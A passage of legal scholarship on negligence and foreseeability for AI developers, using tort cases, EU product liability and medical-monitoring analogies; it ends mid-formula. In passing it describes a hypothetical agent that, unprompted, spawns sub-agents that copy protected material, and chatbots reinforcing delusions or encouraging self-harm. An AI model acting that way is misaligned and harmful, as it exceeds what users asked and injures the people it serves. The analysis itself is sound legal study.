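Several scholars have argued that if even the builders of an AI system cannot predict what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to. Abungu thinks this gets responsibility backwards. His argument covers only personal injury claims against developers of AI agents that carry out several steps with little or no human supervision.

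He begins by arguing that unpredictability results partly from developers' choices. He uses an idea from Selbst and two co-authors, the abstraction choice, which is an engineer's decision about what to leave out of a problem. Someone designing a coffee machine, for example, treats it as a device that turns water and beans into coffee and doesn't consider where the beans come from. Similarly, a developer training a large neural network defines success as accurate output, lets the training process find a way to produce it, and leaves out whether anyone will be able to follow the reasoning. Developers pass over rule-based systems and simple decision trees, which are easier to follow, because they are less accurate.

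Developers also choose how much autonomy to give a system. In reinforcement learning, they specify what to reward and let the model find its own ways to earn it. In doing so, they give up the ability to specify what the model will do in every situation.

Abungu concludes that a company that chose performance over predictability should not escape a claim on the grounds that its system was unpredictable. He points out that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct deprived the plaintiff of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case he cites, a father and his young son drowned unseen in a motel pool. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths.

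Abungu would change the law mainly at the duty stage, because a judge can end the case there before a jury hears it. Courts in Oregon effectively presume foreseeability, so he would leave their approach alone. Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption of duty but allow policy reasons to defeat it. Abungu would accept such reasons only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. He proposes the largest change for states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts. Judges there would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against what people intended) of the developer's agent.

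Abungu gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under a fact-specific rule, the family must show at the outset that the developer could have expected this error. The developer will answer that the error arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and the judge may dismiss the case. Under Abungu's rule, the family has to show only that a malfunction injured someone. The jury then decides whether the developer designed and tested the agent carefully, so the developer can still win.

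The proposal would probably make little difference in the two states with the best-known chatbot cases. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), California's Supreme Court told judges to consider, at the duty stage, whether a general category of conduct is likely enough to cause a kind of harm. Florida's Supreme Court similarly asked in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) whether the defendant had created a general "zone of risk". The families suing in San Francisco are therefore more likely to lose on breach or proximate cause than on duty, and Abungu would leave those two issues to juries under the existing rules.

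### Whether developers really had a choice

A decision tree may be able to predict which pneumonia patients will die, but it cannot comfort a widower or reorganise an operating schedule from a typed request. Nobody has built a transparent system that can do these things as well as a large language model, so OpenAI could not have released an equally capable ChatGPT whose reasoning its engineers fully understood. Its only alternatives were to release something much less useful or to release nothing.

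Abungu accepts that transparent models are usually less accurate, but replies that companies have treated interpretability as secondary and that common practice in an industry does not make a design reasonable. This is fair criticism of how companies spend their research money, but it does not show that a better design was available. This question also matters in products liability. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that a safer product may not count as a reasonable alternative if it lacks the AI system's special advantages.

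If Abungu dropped the claim about alternatives and argued instead that whoever profits from an unpredictable machine should be liable for the unexpected harm it causes, he would be arguing for strict liability. That argument applies equally to a developer that took every sensible precaution. He avoids this result only by keeping the ordinary test of breach. His point about autonomy is more persuasive. The hospital agent's developer may be unable to make the underlying model transparent, but it can decide whether the agent may change the surgical list by itself or must wait for a nurse's approval. A jury can understand that decision and weigh its disadvantages.

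Herbosch reaches a similar result without a special rule for AI. He argues that negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and that everyone knows AI systems make mistakes. A court can therefore treat the choice to rely on one like any other decision to take a risk and ask whether it was reasonable, just as it can judge a doctor's treatment without expecting the doctor to save every patient. He suspects that many writers who see a crisis of foreseeability credit today's systems with the powers of a hypothetical human-level AI.

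Herbosch is confident partly because he assumes that existing AI is limited to specific tasks whose dangers are easy to identify, such as a car crash or a wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT is not limited in this way and may discuss a medicine, a divorce and a firearm with the same person in one evening. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous systems could make even the category of harm unpredictable, but the harms alleged in most of the pending lawsuits are still of a predictable kind. OpenAI listed encouragement of self-harm and material useful for planning violence among GPT-4's potential harms in a document it published with the model in March 2023. It would struggle to argue that no reasonable developer would have thought of them.

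Herbosch does want some adjustments. In a shorter article, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he acknowledges that AI's complexity makes negligence hard to prove. He suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that a developer would have to pay for the harm it causes without proof of fault.

### When ignorance is an excuse

A developer may not have known about a danger that others had already described, or that a few tests would have revealed. American courts worked out how to treat such ignorance largely in cases about asbestos and medicines.

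In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its own product, which means keeping up with research and testing the product as thoroughly as the danger requires. Clarence Borel had installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, breathing asbestos dust as he worked, and died of the resulting disease before the trial. The manufacturers said they could not have known of the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s, although doctors had been writing about asbestos disease for decades. There was evidence that none of the companies had ever tested how their products affected the people who installed them, and the court upheld the verdict against them.

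Applied to AI, *Borel* means that a developer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know of a danger it never looked for. If outside researchers have published evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions, a court will presume that the developer knew of it. If nobody has studied a danger but it is plausible and serious, the developer may have had a duty to study it, either before release or by watching for harm afterwards.

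In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), another asbestos case, the manufacturers wanted to argue that the danger had been unknowable when they sold the products, which is known as the state-of-the-art defence. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to allow it. For a short time, manufacturers could therefore be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that even the best available research could not have revealed. The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier. It also observed that what science knows at a given time depends partly on how much an industry has spent on safety research. Like the court, Abungu treats an industry's ignorance as partly its own doing.

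The same court partly retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic when she was a small child in the early 1960s. The court held that the drug's manufacturer had to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about, and limited *Beshada* to its own facts. But the court still expected the manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge, required it to warn people promptly once it learned of a danger, and made it prove that the information had not been available earlier.

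Most American courts now agree that a manufacturer need not warn of an unknowable danger, though they usually require the plaintiff to prove that the danger was knowable. *Feldman* puts the burden on the manufacturer instead, which would suit AI cases better. The developer has the test results, the complaints and the internal messages, so it can more easily show what it could not have discovered. A court could adopt this rule without accepting Abungu's claim that opacity was avoidable.

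### The development-risk defence in Europe

The European Union allows a similar excuse even though its product rules do not otherwise require proof of fault. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products, but software that a company substantially modifies after that date counts as a new product.

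The new directive covers software, including AI that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Under the directive's introductory recitals, information is not a product, which leaves a gap that matters for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old directive by a reader of an Austrian newspaper column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could compare its model's medical advice to that column, but the injured user would reply that the fault lay in the software that produced the advice.

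Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is objective and based on the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that its own engineers were unaware of the problem or that its competitors missed it too.

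An English decision under the 1985 rules suggests that the defence will rarely excuse a chatbot's mistakes. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some blood was infected but for a time could not tell which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. Chatbot developers are in a similar position, because they know that their models sometimes give false medical advice but cannot say in which conversations. The recitals to the new directive similarly state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

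The new directive also changes how long the manufacturer must keep up with science. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply software updates has control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may therefore have to meet this test for as long as the service lasts. Suppose it releases a model in 2027, researchers reveal a serious defect in 2028, and the company keeps the model running unchanged. If the defect injures a user in 2029, the company cannot use the defence. It also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after release, if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused the defect.

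Member states can exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive. They may keep existing exclusions, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. The outcome of a case about an undiscoverable defect may therefore depend on the country where it is heard. New disclosure duties and presumptions will also make it easier for claimants to prove a defect. England is no longer bound by EU directives and still applies the 1985 rules through the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

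### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred a cruder version of the argument. Under AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. Without further instructions, the agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say that it makes a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. For example, the agent's ability to predict consequences would be evidence of their foresight. This seems risky, because an agent may predict something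 that no employee of the developer considered. The agent's safeguards are better evidence because people decided which ones to build.

AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under the law, OpenAI may not tell a California jury that it owes nothing because ChatGPT acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable developer would have expected what ChatGPT did. The same engineer might give much the same testimony for either argument, so judges will have to decide which one the company is making.

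### Foreseeing violence by a user

Foreseeability is hardest to establish when a user injures someone else. People generally have no legal duty to control others, but some relationships create one. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

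OpenAI now faces a similar claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued both the company and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she alleges Ikner, a student there, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She says ChatGPT should have had a safeguard to alert someone that the police might need to step in. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her claim that the company "should have realized" where his questions, taken together, would lead. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued, as Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

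OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. The company told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) likewise argues that Ikner's questions did not obviously reveal murderous intent. The parties also dispute whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI's conduct. Joshi says it does not, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

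*Tarasoff* gives her limited help. Poddar's psychologist was treating him, had professional standards to apply, and heard him say he would kill someone. But anyone meeting a friend for lunch might ask when a building is busy. A Florida appeals court also declined to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because it doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence reliably.

The number of users makes prediction even harder. Suppose 70 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or one in ten million, are planning an attack. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent user in a thousand would flag 63 attackers and about 700,000 other people. Human reviewers could rule out many of the false alarms, but OpenAI could not call the police about everyone on the list. Joshi's best answer is that the questions were far more revealing together than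 any one of them was alone, and that a computer can check them together. Whether that is true depends on what Ikner typed and in what order.

Joshi has a better chance if she concentrates on what ChatGPT did. Florida's rule that defendants have no duty to prevent other people's crimes is weaker when the defendant's own conduct increased the danger, and under *McCain* the judge would consider whether OpenAI had created a general zone of risk. A duty to warn would require OpenAI to have recognised that this particular user was dangerous, but a duty to design ChatGPT to give less help to people planning attacks would require only that it expected some users to be dangerous. OpenAI had acknowledged that danger two years before the shooting. Joshi would still have to convince a jury that a reasonable safeguard would have detected that these questions were part of a plan, and that the attack would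 not have happened as it did without ChatGPT's answers.

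## What medicine does when it does not know how a treatment works

Doctors, too, cause injuries that they can foresee in general but not in individual cases. Nobody has fully explained how electroconvulsive therapy relieves depression or how anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness. A psychiatrist who prescribes the antipsychotic drug clozapine knows that it will destroy white blood cells in some patients, but not which ones. The law allows these treatments but does not excuse every injury they cause. Courts ask whether the doctor had good grounds for choosing the treatment and then managed it carefully, which they can check without knowing how the treatment works. Careful management usually means starting with a low dose, watching the patient, adjusting the dose, keeping a record and stopping if necessary.

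### Bolam and the doctors who disagreed

In August 1954 Mr Bolam, a voluntary patient at Friern Hospital in London, had electroconvulsive therapy, in which a doctor passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant. Staff supported his chin and shoulders, and nurses stood by in case he fell off the couch, but nobody held the rest of his body still. The convulsions fractured both his hip sockets.

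In *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, the retired appeal judge Sir Henry Brooke (2015) describes the Bolam trial. Bolam complained that the hospital had given him no relaxant, restraint or warning, and doctors disagreed about all three. Many opposed relaxants in such cases, and some thought restraint made fractures more likely. One defence witness did not want a warning to give a mentally ill patient a reason to refuse the only treatment that might help. *Does doctor know best?* (Shuaib and Shuaib, 2009) puts the risk that nobody mentioned to Bolam at 1 in 10,000.

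Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body" of doctors skilled in the field, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. English lawyers still call his rule the Bolam test.

The test lets the profession judge the size of a risk it may not have measured. According to *Molecular mechanisms underlying electroconvulsive therapy-induced amnestic deficits*, older Western studies found injuries to muscles or bones in 20 to 40 per cent of patients treated without relaxants. Those studies may have counted minor injuries that the doctors in *Bolam* would have ignored. A later Indian study found only one spinal injury among 50 patients, and it caused no symptoms. Still, 1 in 10,000 is so far below 20 per cent that a court today would want to know where the lower figure came from.

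English law no longer applies the Bolam test to warnings. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. Mr Bolam might therefore win today on the missing warning if he could show that he would have refused the treatment. The Bolam test still governs which treatments a doctor may reasonably offer, as *Critical care and the law* explains.

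### When the experts' reasons are not good enough

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) gave judges a limited power to reject expert opinion. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble. After each of two severe attacks, a nurse called the senior doctor, who did not come. A third attack stopped his heart and caused severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have attended. But the senior doctor said she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had come, so the family had to prove that leaving the tube out would itself have been negligent. Five experts said any competent doctor would have used one, and three disagreed.

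The House of Lords ruled against the family. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", but that this would rarely happen. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The three experts' view met this test because inserting the tube would have meant anaesthetising a small child and putting him on a ventilator, which is itself dangerous. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) objects that judges ordinarily choose between rival experts, and that they must give way to a minority whose logic they doubt only in medical cases.

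The Lords also discussed *Hucks v Cole* (1968), in which the court had rejected the experts' reasons. A family doctor was treating a new mother for septic spots. He knew from a laboratory report that penicillin would kill the bacteria, but he ended her course of a weaker antibiotic before the sores had healed and gave her nothing else. She nearly died of blood poisoning. Three doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs said that when a profession knowingly takes even a small risk of grave danger, the court must examine its reasons, particularly if the risk is easy and cheap to avoid.

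Sachs's reasoning applies easily to software. Suppose that every major chatbot will write a timetable for stopping anti-seizure drugs, and that an inexpensive check would prevent this. A developer could call three rivals as witnesses to say that they don't use the check either, but a judge following Sachs would ask them why they don't.

### The respectable minority

American courts protect doctors in much the same way. Under the respectable minority rule, also called the two schools of thought doctrine, a doctor may use a treatment that some competent colleagues support even if most prefer another. States disagree about how much support is enough. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), required a "considerable number" of respected professionals. The Texas Supreme Court had rejected that approach in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), partly because jurors might think they had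 to poll the profession, and instead asked what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done.

Psychiatry's best-known dispute over the respectable minority rule ended in a settlement rather than a judgment. In 1979 Rafael Osheroff, a kidney specialist with severe depression, spent seven months at Chestnut Lodge, a private hospital in Maryland that treated him with intensive psychotherapy and no antidepressants. He got worse. His family moved him to another hospital, where he improved within weeks on medication. He then sued Chestnut Lodge. The psychiatrist Gerald Klerman later argued that treatments without support from controlled trials should not have the same standing as treatments with it. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, replied that the rule existed to stop one school from imposing its standards on another.

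Klerman's side of the argument suits AI better. Suppose one developer has its chatbot keep talking to a suicidal user, while another has its chatbot give a helpline number and end the conversation. Either policy might be reasonable, and a court should hesitate to fault a developer for choosing the less popular one. But a developer with millions of conversations can compare the two policies, which Chestnut Lodge could hardly have done with its few patients. If the developer never made that comparison, the support of a few other companies should count for little.

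### Helling v. Carey and the one patient in 25,000

Following professional custom did not protect the doctors in *Helling v. Carey*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 1974. Barbara Helling first saw two eye specialists in 1959 and returned repeatedly from 1963 about her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure inside her eyes for the first time. She had glaucoma, in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve, and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma. One defendant put the incidence in that age group at about 1 in 25,000 or less, compared with 2 or 3 per cent among older people.

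The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed and held them negligent as a matter of law, leaving only damages for a new trial. The test was simple, harmless, fairly cheap and required no judgement, and the blindness it could prevent was permanent. The court thought that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as people over 40, and it quoted Judge Hand's opinion about the tugs without radios. Justice Robert Utter agreed with the result but was uncomfortable calling the doctors careless when they had done everything their profession asked. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, and he was willing to do so.

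The court compared the cost of one test with the loss of one woman's sight. But the doctors could not know which patient had the disease, so the precaution was to test every young patient. If a test cost $5, finding one case would cost about $125,000, before any follow-up. There would be a lot of follow-up, because only about one person in ten with raised eye pressure has glaucoma, according to Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*. They thought screening by pressure was justified only in combination with a visual field test. The court did not make this calculation, though saving a young woman's sight may well be worth $125,000 and some false alarms.

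In 1975, Washington's legislature passed a law meant to restore the professional standard, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the majority of the state's Supreme Court interpreted the law in a way that avoided this. The law's first draft had referred to the skill "practiced" by others in the profession, and the final version said "possessed". The majority reasoned that eye doctors possessed the skill to do the extra tests, even if they did not customarily do them. Two judges protested that this defeated the purpose of the law. Few other states have followed *Helling*, and even the majority in *Gates* called its rule "limited" and stressed that the tests were simple, inexpensive, conclusive and free of risk.

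### Clozapine and the blood count

Regulators specified in advance what doctors prescribing clozapine should measure, how often, and which result should make them stop treatment, whereas Helling learned what precaution her doctors owed her only after she had lost her sight.

Doctors prescribe clozapine to people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. How it works is "not fully established", according to *Enhancing Psychiatry Residents’ Knowledge and Comfort With Clozapine Prescribing Through Educational Interventions*. But in the best-known trial, 30 per cent of patients responded to it, compared with 4 per cent on an older drug. Clozapine can also cause a collapse in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* that 17 patients had this reaction within six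 months of the drug's introduction in Finland in 1975, and 8 of them died. Several countries withdrew the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, approved it in 1989 on the condition that patients had regular blood tests.

Under the current American label, the FDA's *CLOZARIL (clozapine) tablets, for oral use*, patients start on 12.5 milligrams once or twice a day. If they tolerate it, the doctor raises the daily total by 25 to 50 milligrams at a time, to reach 300 to 450 milligrams after two weeks. Anyone who misses more than two days goes back to 12.5 milligrams. The slow start protects patients from fainting and seizures, which depend on the dose, but it does not prevent the loss of neutrophils. According to the generic drug's label, as reproduced by DrugCentral, that loss does not depend on the dose and its mechanism is unknown, so the doctor has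 to count the neutrophils.

The label calls for a count before treatment, weekly counts for the first six months, counts every two weeks for the next six, and monthly counts after that. Doctors then follow fixed steps based on the results, with a separate scale for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless inherited tendency to low counts.

| Neutrophils per microlitre of blood | Most patients | Patients with benign ethnic neutropenia |
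|---|---|---|
| 1,500 or more | Start or continue, with routine tests | Start or continue, with routine tests |
| 1,000 to 1,499 | Do not start; if already on the drug, continue and test three times a week | Start or continue, with routine tests |
| 500 to 999 | Pause and test daily; resume at 1,000 | Do not start; if already on the drug, continue and test three times a week |
| Below 500 | Stop and test daily; restart only after recovery and if the benefits outweigh the risks | Stop and test daily; restart only after recovery and if the benefits outweigh the risks |

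Nobody derived these numbers from a theory of the disease. Britain set its original limits with a wide safety margin "but arbitrarily", according to *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias*, and the United States used the same limits until it lowered its own in 2015. The separate scale matters because up to 80 per cent of people of black African or Caribbean descent have the gene variant linked to low counts. Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues (2025), in *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, complained that European rules still lacked one and so kept many of these people off the drug.

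Verdoux and colleagues also report an analysis of 108 studies, covering nearly 450,000 users, in which 0.9 per cent developed severe neutropenia (a count of 500 or less) and one user in 7,700 died of it. About 84 per cent of severe cases began in the first 18 weeks. Severe cases were as common after compulsory testing began in 1990 as before, so testing does not prevent the collapse, but it gives the doctor time to stop the drug before an infection kills the patient. Nearly half of the affected Finnish patients died, whereas the later figures imply about one death for every 70 severe cases, though better treatment of infections must explain some of the improvement.

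For years, American pharmacists could dispense clozapine only if the doctor, pharmacy and patient had all enrolled in a national programme and the doctor had reported the patient's blood counts. The FDA (2025) ended the programme on June 13, 2025. After reviewing some 20 years of data, it concluded that doctors understood the danger much better than in 1989 and that the label's warnings were now sufficient. Patients and carers had also told its advisers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA still considers the risk potentially fatal and recommends the same blood tests, so a doctor who skips them would still have trouble defending that decision to a jury.

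Preusch and colleagues found that new prescriptions then rose gradually, from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 patients a month between March 2025 and April 2026. They had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the rise, and they did not measure deaths. Strict testing had another drawback. Verdoux and colleagues say that doctors who overestimate the danger to the blood tend to neglect side effects that kill more often, such as pneumonia and inflammation of the heart.

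### Anaesthesia and the Harvard standards

Anaesthetists watch patients minute by minute for signs of trouble. In 1985 the nine hospitals linked to Harvard Medical School adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, and published them in 1986. The standards required an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and to monitor the heart's rhythm, the breathing and the circulation continuously. Alarms had to sound if the breathing tube came loose from the ventilator or if the gas contained too little oxygen. The standards did not specify which drugs to use. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in October 1986.

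In 1989, John Eichhorn, who led the writing of the standards, reviewed serious accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among about a million relatively healthy patients. Before the standards, there were 10 accidents among 757,000 patients, or 1 in 75,700, and five of the 10 were fatal. Afterwards, there was one accident among 244,000 patients, and it was not fatal.

These figures are weaker evidence for the standards than they seem. At the old rate, the hospitals would have expected only about three accidents in the later period. If all 11 had been scattered at random among the million patients, there would have been about a 21 per cent chance of one or none falling in the later period. Training and equipment were also improving, and hospitals were buying pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure blood oxygen, although the first standards did not require them. In a trial published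 in 1993, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but complications and deaths were about equally common in the two groups. At Harvard's old accident rate, though, a trial of that size would probably not include even one such accident.

Nobody fully understands how anaesthesia works, but most people would still expect an anaesthetist to keep the alarms on, because the danger of a loose breathing tube is well known and an alarm is cheap. AI developers are often in the same position. They may not know why a model recommended a dangerous dose, but any pharmacist can tell them what the dose would do.

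### A treatment with no doctor in the room

A psychiatrist who prescribes clozapine knows the patient's history and other medicines, explains the dangers, obtains consent and sees the blood results. By default, a chatbot company does none of this. It may know nothing about a user except what they have typed. The user has not agreed to be treated and may not think of the conversation as treatment. If someone follows bad advice and ends up in hospital, the company may never find out.

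The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* compares using a chatbot for therapy without a clinician to taking an over-the-counter remedy. A clinician would prescribe the chatbot, check whether it was helping and deal with any harm. Nicholas Jacobson, a contributor who helped run a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, calls the results strong but points out that people were monitoring the chatbot, so a company that offers an unmonitored one cannot rely on those results alone.

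A doctor who uses AI may need to know more about it than about a drug. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to diagnostic systems and argues that doctors have no duty to follow one merely because it is more accurate than they are on average. In her view, a hospital must also have endorsed the system, and the doctor must be able to judge whether its output makes sense for the patient. She cites research in which some widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. One reason to ask more of AI is that a doctor can usually see how a patient responds to a drug and change course, whereas a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed until it is too late. Berz does not discuss chatbots, but mistakes in some of their advice can also go unnoticed. For example, a user wrongly told that her chest pain is harmless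 may not come back to report the mistake.

Scale is the other big difference. A psychiatrist who changes a dose changes it for one patient, but an update to ChatGPT can change the "treatment" for hundreds of millions of people in a few days. A risk of 1 in 25,000, which eye doctors thought too small to test for, would affect 28,000 of 700 million weekly users. Scale does not make every precaution worthwhile, because the drawbacks of some precautions also grow with the number of users. A filter that wrongly blocks one useful answer in a thousand, for example, will block a great many. But an eye doctor pays for each test, while a developer pays once to design a filter and then relatively little to run it on each conversation. The argument in *Helling* is therefore often stronger for software than it was for glaucoma.

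Deference to professional opinion is the part of the medical standard least suited to AI. The *Bolam* test depends on a profession with its own training and discipline, whose members use their judgement about a particular patient. AI developers have no such profession, and Choi would not yet judge them by the standard of customary care. But a court can demand good reasons from any company, as in *Bolitho* and *Hucks*, because that demand does not depend on the existence of a profession.

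Starting with a low dose can also work for AI, if the dose is taken to be the number of people exposed and how much each of them uses the system. A developer can give a new model to 1 per cent of its users, or limit its memory and the length of conversations at first. If 1 per cent is 7 million people, a harm that strikes one in 25,000 would injure about 280 of them, compared with 28,000 in a full release. The pilot must also last long enough. Most cases of severe neutropenia appear within 18 weeks, but very few would appear in the first two days. If the suspected harm comes from months of nightly conversation, a developer that goes from 1 per cent of users to all of them in a week will learn almost nothing about it from the pilot. Psychiatrists have proposed certifying chatbots in stages for similar reasons.

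Monitoring is harder. A developer usually has an exact record of what its model wrote, which is more than most psychiatrists have of their own sessions, but it cannot see what the user did next. To find out, it would have to follow up with users who agree to it and give doctors and families an easy way to report injuries. Delusion also has no equivalent of the blood count used to monitor patients on clozapine. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist who also contributed to the Academy's publication, notes that the relevant data in mental health are subjective and scattered over time. A developer can still measure something useful, such as how often its model agrees with a delusional belief in test conversations, and decide beforehand what rate will make it act. The clozapine limits were arbitrary at first, and regulators improved them later. Experience with those limits also shows that one limit may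 not suit everyone and that people tend to monitor what is easy to count.

A developer cannot obtain consent as a surgeon does, by sitting down with the patient and answering questions. Few users read the terms of service, and a person in a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh a warning. The duty to warn still makes sense, and the test in *Montgomery* is a reasonable guide to what the warning should say. A person about to ask a chatbot about stopping a medicine would want to know that the chatbot sometimes gets doses wrong, and the warning should appear at that point in the conversation. When a user cannot use a warning, the developer has to rely more on the system's design. A pharmacist, who also deals with strangers, may be a better model for the developer than a doctor.

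A developer can keep records and stop more easily than a hospital can. It can log which version of the model gave each answer and why it changed the previous version, and it can withdraw a bad version from everybody within hours. But stopping can also cause harm. Under the clozapine label, doctors ending treatment should reduce the dose over one or two weeks if the patient's blood count is normal, because psychosis may return, but should stop the drug at once if the count falls below 500. Likewise, a developer might give notice before it retires a chatbot that lonely people have come to depend on, but should withdraw it the same day if it has begun encouraging users to kill themselves.

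## What ground engineering and environmental management do under uncertainty

Civil engineers also have to start work before they know all the facts. Boreholes sample a tiny part of the soil under a city, and nobody sees the rest until someone digs. Agencies that manage rivers and forests cannot count every fish or test a policy on an identical river first. Both fields have formal methods for going ahead anyway, provided that someone monitors the results and is ready to change course. An AI developer that releases a model and promises to "monitor and adjust" is proposing something similar, and engineers and judges have had decades to learn when such promises fail.

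### Peck's observational method

An engineer who is unsure how strong the soil is can design for the worst case, which wastes money if the soil turns out to be ordinary. Designing for ordinary soil is cheaper but dangerous if the soil is bad. In 1969 the American engineer Ralph Peck described a way round this choice in a lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*. The engineer follows eight steps:

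1. Explore the ground well enough to learn its general character.
2. Work out the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable ones that the evidence allows.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure during construction, and calculate what the readings should be if the design assumptions are right.
5. Calculate what the same readings would be in the most unfavourable conditions.
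6. Decide in advance what to do about every significant departure from the expected readings.
7. Take the measurements as the work proceeds.
8. Change the design to suit the ground as it turns out to be.

One of Peck's examples was a deep excavation in Chicago. The contractor propped the walls apart with lighter steel struts than a cautious design would have used and measured the load in every strut. It kept spare struts ready but needed only a few of them.

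Peck held that engineers must not use the method if they cannot alter the design during construction. They must also have a plan for every bad condition the readings might reveal. Because most ground is ordinary, a builder who skips this planning will usually have no trouble and may even win praise for saving money.

The time needed to respond determines where the trigger should be. Suppose a wall becomes dangerous when it has moved 100 millimetres, it could move 5 millimetres a day, staff read the instruments every two days, and fitting an extra strut takes four days. The latest safe trigger is

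danger level − (fastest likely movement per day × days needed to notice and respond)

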